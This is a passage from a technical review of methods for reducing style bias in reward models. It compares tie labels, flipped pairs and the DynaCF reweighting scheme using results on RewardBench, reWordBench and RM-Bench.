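| None | 3.5 | −7.0 | 7.0 | 9.2 |
| Unrelated prompt | 5.4 | 0.7 | 7.2 | 8.1 |
| Paraphrase | 3.3 | −7.6 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Matched content | 3.4 | −5.3 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| Unrelated prompt and matched content | 4.6 | −1.1 | 5.7 | 11.3 |

Srivastava and colleagues write that every version with ties beat the version without them, but in their charts, paraphrase and matched-content ties did slightly worse than no ties on RewardBench, and unrelated-prompt ties did about a point worse on reWordBench. The reWordBench difference may be noise, since they report a 9.1-point lead for the unrelated-prompt version in another comparison on that benchmark.

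Unrelated-prompt ties gave the best RewardBench average, and all of the gain came from Chat Hard. They raised accuracy there by 7.7 points over the version without ties and changed the other three sections by at most 0.3 points. Srivastava and colleagues explain that these ties teach a model to reward bullet points only when the answer is relevant to the question. The model therefore has to check relevance first, which helps on Chat Hard. But by their explanation, it can still prefer bullet points in relevant answers, as it can with RRM.

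Matched-content ties did best on reWordBench, 3.3 points above the version without ties. This fits the theory, because both answers address the question and the tie acts directly on the style preferences that matter in use. The same ties lowered the Reasoning score by 2.5 points. False ties may be the cause. If the rewriter tries to give a wrong solution the content of a right one but leaves a mistake in it, the label trains the model to overlook that mistake. The researchers inspected the pairs and found that the content didn't match perfectly, but they don't report how often the match failed.

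Paraphrase ties made almost no difference to either average. Paraphrasing risks changing the content, and Srivastava and colleagues point out that its changes in style also don't resemble the variety of styles a reward model has to score in use. Crome's filter may also have discarded most of the good paraphrases, since an ordinary model probably scores them about equally. Wu and colleagues applied no such filter and used a much stronger penalty, so Crome's weak result doesn't show that paraphrases are useless.

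Mixing unrelated-prompt and matched-content ties in equal parts produced results between those of each type alone on both benchmarks. A developer who wants better judgment of relevance and less sensitivity to style could reasonably start with this mix.

The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 provides only limited evidence about the effect of these labels. The ordinary model scored 77.94% on it, RRM 79.90% and Crome with unrelated-prompt ties 81.86%. The domain has only 102 questions, so each increase is about two questions. The paper doesn't give a score for Crome without ties, so the gain may not come from the tie labels.

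### Weights instead of labels

DynaCF, which Liu, Miao and colleagues published in June 2026, doesn't label its edited responses. It uses them to set the weights of the ordinary pairs, as follows:

1. Before training, fixed rules make several edited versions of each chosen response.
2. At each training step, the current reward model scores the chosen response, its edited versions and the rejected response.
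3. A sensitivity score s adds up two things: the average change in the chosen response's lead after editing, and a penalty for the share of edits that make it lose.
4. The pair's usual loss is multiplied by a weight of 1 − s, or by 0.1 if that is larger.

If the chosen response leads by 1.2 points with bold type and by 0.7 without it, s is 0.5 and the pair counts half as much as usual. An average change of 0.9 points or more reduces the weight to the minimum.

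A response with no formatting or filler to remove has no edited version, so its pair keeps its full weight. This shifts the data towards pairs in which a plain response won. In the model that detects only bullets, with bulleted responses winning 60% of the pairs, the weights would reduce the best bonus from 0.41 to 0.19. Because the weights return to 1 as the bonus shrinks, they can't reduce it to zero and shouldn't overshoot as flipped pairs do.

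This self-correction works only if the weights are recomputed as the model changes. Liu, Miao and colleagues tested how often to do this, using a reward model built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B. The table gives accuracy (%) on RM-Bench.

| When the weights were computed | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never (ordinary training) | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 69.0 |
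| Once, before training | 88.7 | 72.1 | 38.5 | 66.4 |
| Once, after a short warm-up | 90.0 | 73.2 | 40.2 | 67.7 |
| Every 20% of training | 90.6 | 75.2 | 44.1 | 70.6 |
| Every 5% of training | 91.0 | 77.2 | 48.4 | 72.6 |
| At every step | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 73.1 |

Weights fixed before training did worse than no weights. At that point the model hasn't learned to judge responses, so a change in its scores barely predicts which pairs will later encourage a style bias, and the weights discard useful data more or less at random. Weights fixed after the warm-up, the first 5% of training, also did slightly worse than no weights. The same problem would affect any filter that relies on an early version of the model, though RRM and Crome avoid it by filtering with a fully trained one.

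Besides the gain on Hard, accuracy on Normal, where both answers have the same style, rose by 3.8 points, and accuracy on Easy hardly changed. A correction that only removed a bonus for elaborate style would have raised accuracy on Hard and lowered it on Easy, as the regression method that Shinoda and colleagues tested did. The model therefore seems to have become better at judging content, perhaps because the remaining pairs gave it a clearer signal. Its accuracy on Hard is still only at chance.

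The 8-billion-parameter model gained less. Its accuracy on Normal rose from 76.6% to 78.0%, and its overall score on RewardBench 2 barely changed (67.9% to 68.0%). Stronger models may benefit less from this method, although two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

DynaCF adds only 12 to 13% overhead to training, whereas Crome's training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original. Bad edits also do less harm with DynaCF than with tie labels. If a rule deletes a warning and the model's score changes in response, DynaCF gives the pair less weight, so the model learns more slowly to reward the warning. A false tie label would train it to ignore the warning.

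The method can't add information that the original pairs lack. If nearly every chosen response had bullets, reducing the weight of those pairs would leave little to learn from. The method also examines only the chosen response, so it misses pairs in which the rejected response's style affects the result. Liu, Miao and colleagues list this as a limitation.

### Choosing a label

None of these three studies directly compares tie labels with preference labels by training the same reward model on the same style-swapped pairs with each type of label. Wu and colleagues compared ties of different strengths, and Srivastava and colleagues compared ties made in different ways. Liu and colleagues had earlier removed the ties from RRM's data and saw little change.

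Liu, Miao and colleagues came closest to training on style-only pairs when they trained on the edited responses, which slightly lowered their scores. But they labelled each edited response as better than the original rejected one, so the two answers differed in content. They didn't try the obvious alternative of labelling a chosen response and its own edited version as a tie.

The human votes that Bharadwaj and colleagues collected suggest that whether tie labels or flipped pairs work better depends on the style. Their reward models already chose the version with jargon about half the time, so tie labels would probably have changed little, while flipped pairs brought the rate close to the human one. For lists, both labels would have moved the models away from people's preferences.

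A tie label fits best when people are indifferent between two styles, or when the developer doesn't want a chatbot to get a higher reward just by changing style. Both versions should answer the same prompt, and someone should have checked a sample of pairs for lost content. The rewrites should add the style in some pairs and remove it in others.

Votes on individual pairs are more informative than one overall rate when people have a clear preference that varies with the question. Collecting these votes costs more than any other option here, so it is probably worthwhile only for common styles such as lists and length, and only after a small study has shown that people agree with one another.

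Flipped pairs suit a style, such as jargon, that the reward model clearly favors more than people do, provided the developer stops adding them once the model prefers the style only as often as people do. They work best when the rejected response was already worse.

Leaving the edits unlabelled makes sense when the developer can't verify them well enough to call them ties, or when rules can remove a style but no reliable rewriter can add it. The ordinary data must still include enough pairs in which the plainer response won. A developer could also combine the two approaches by weighting the ordinary pairs and labelling the small set of rewrites that people have checked as ties, though none of these studies tried this.
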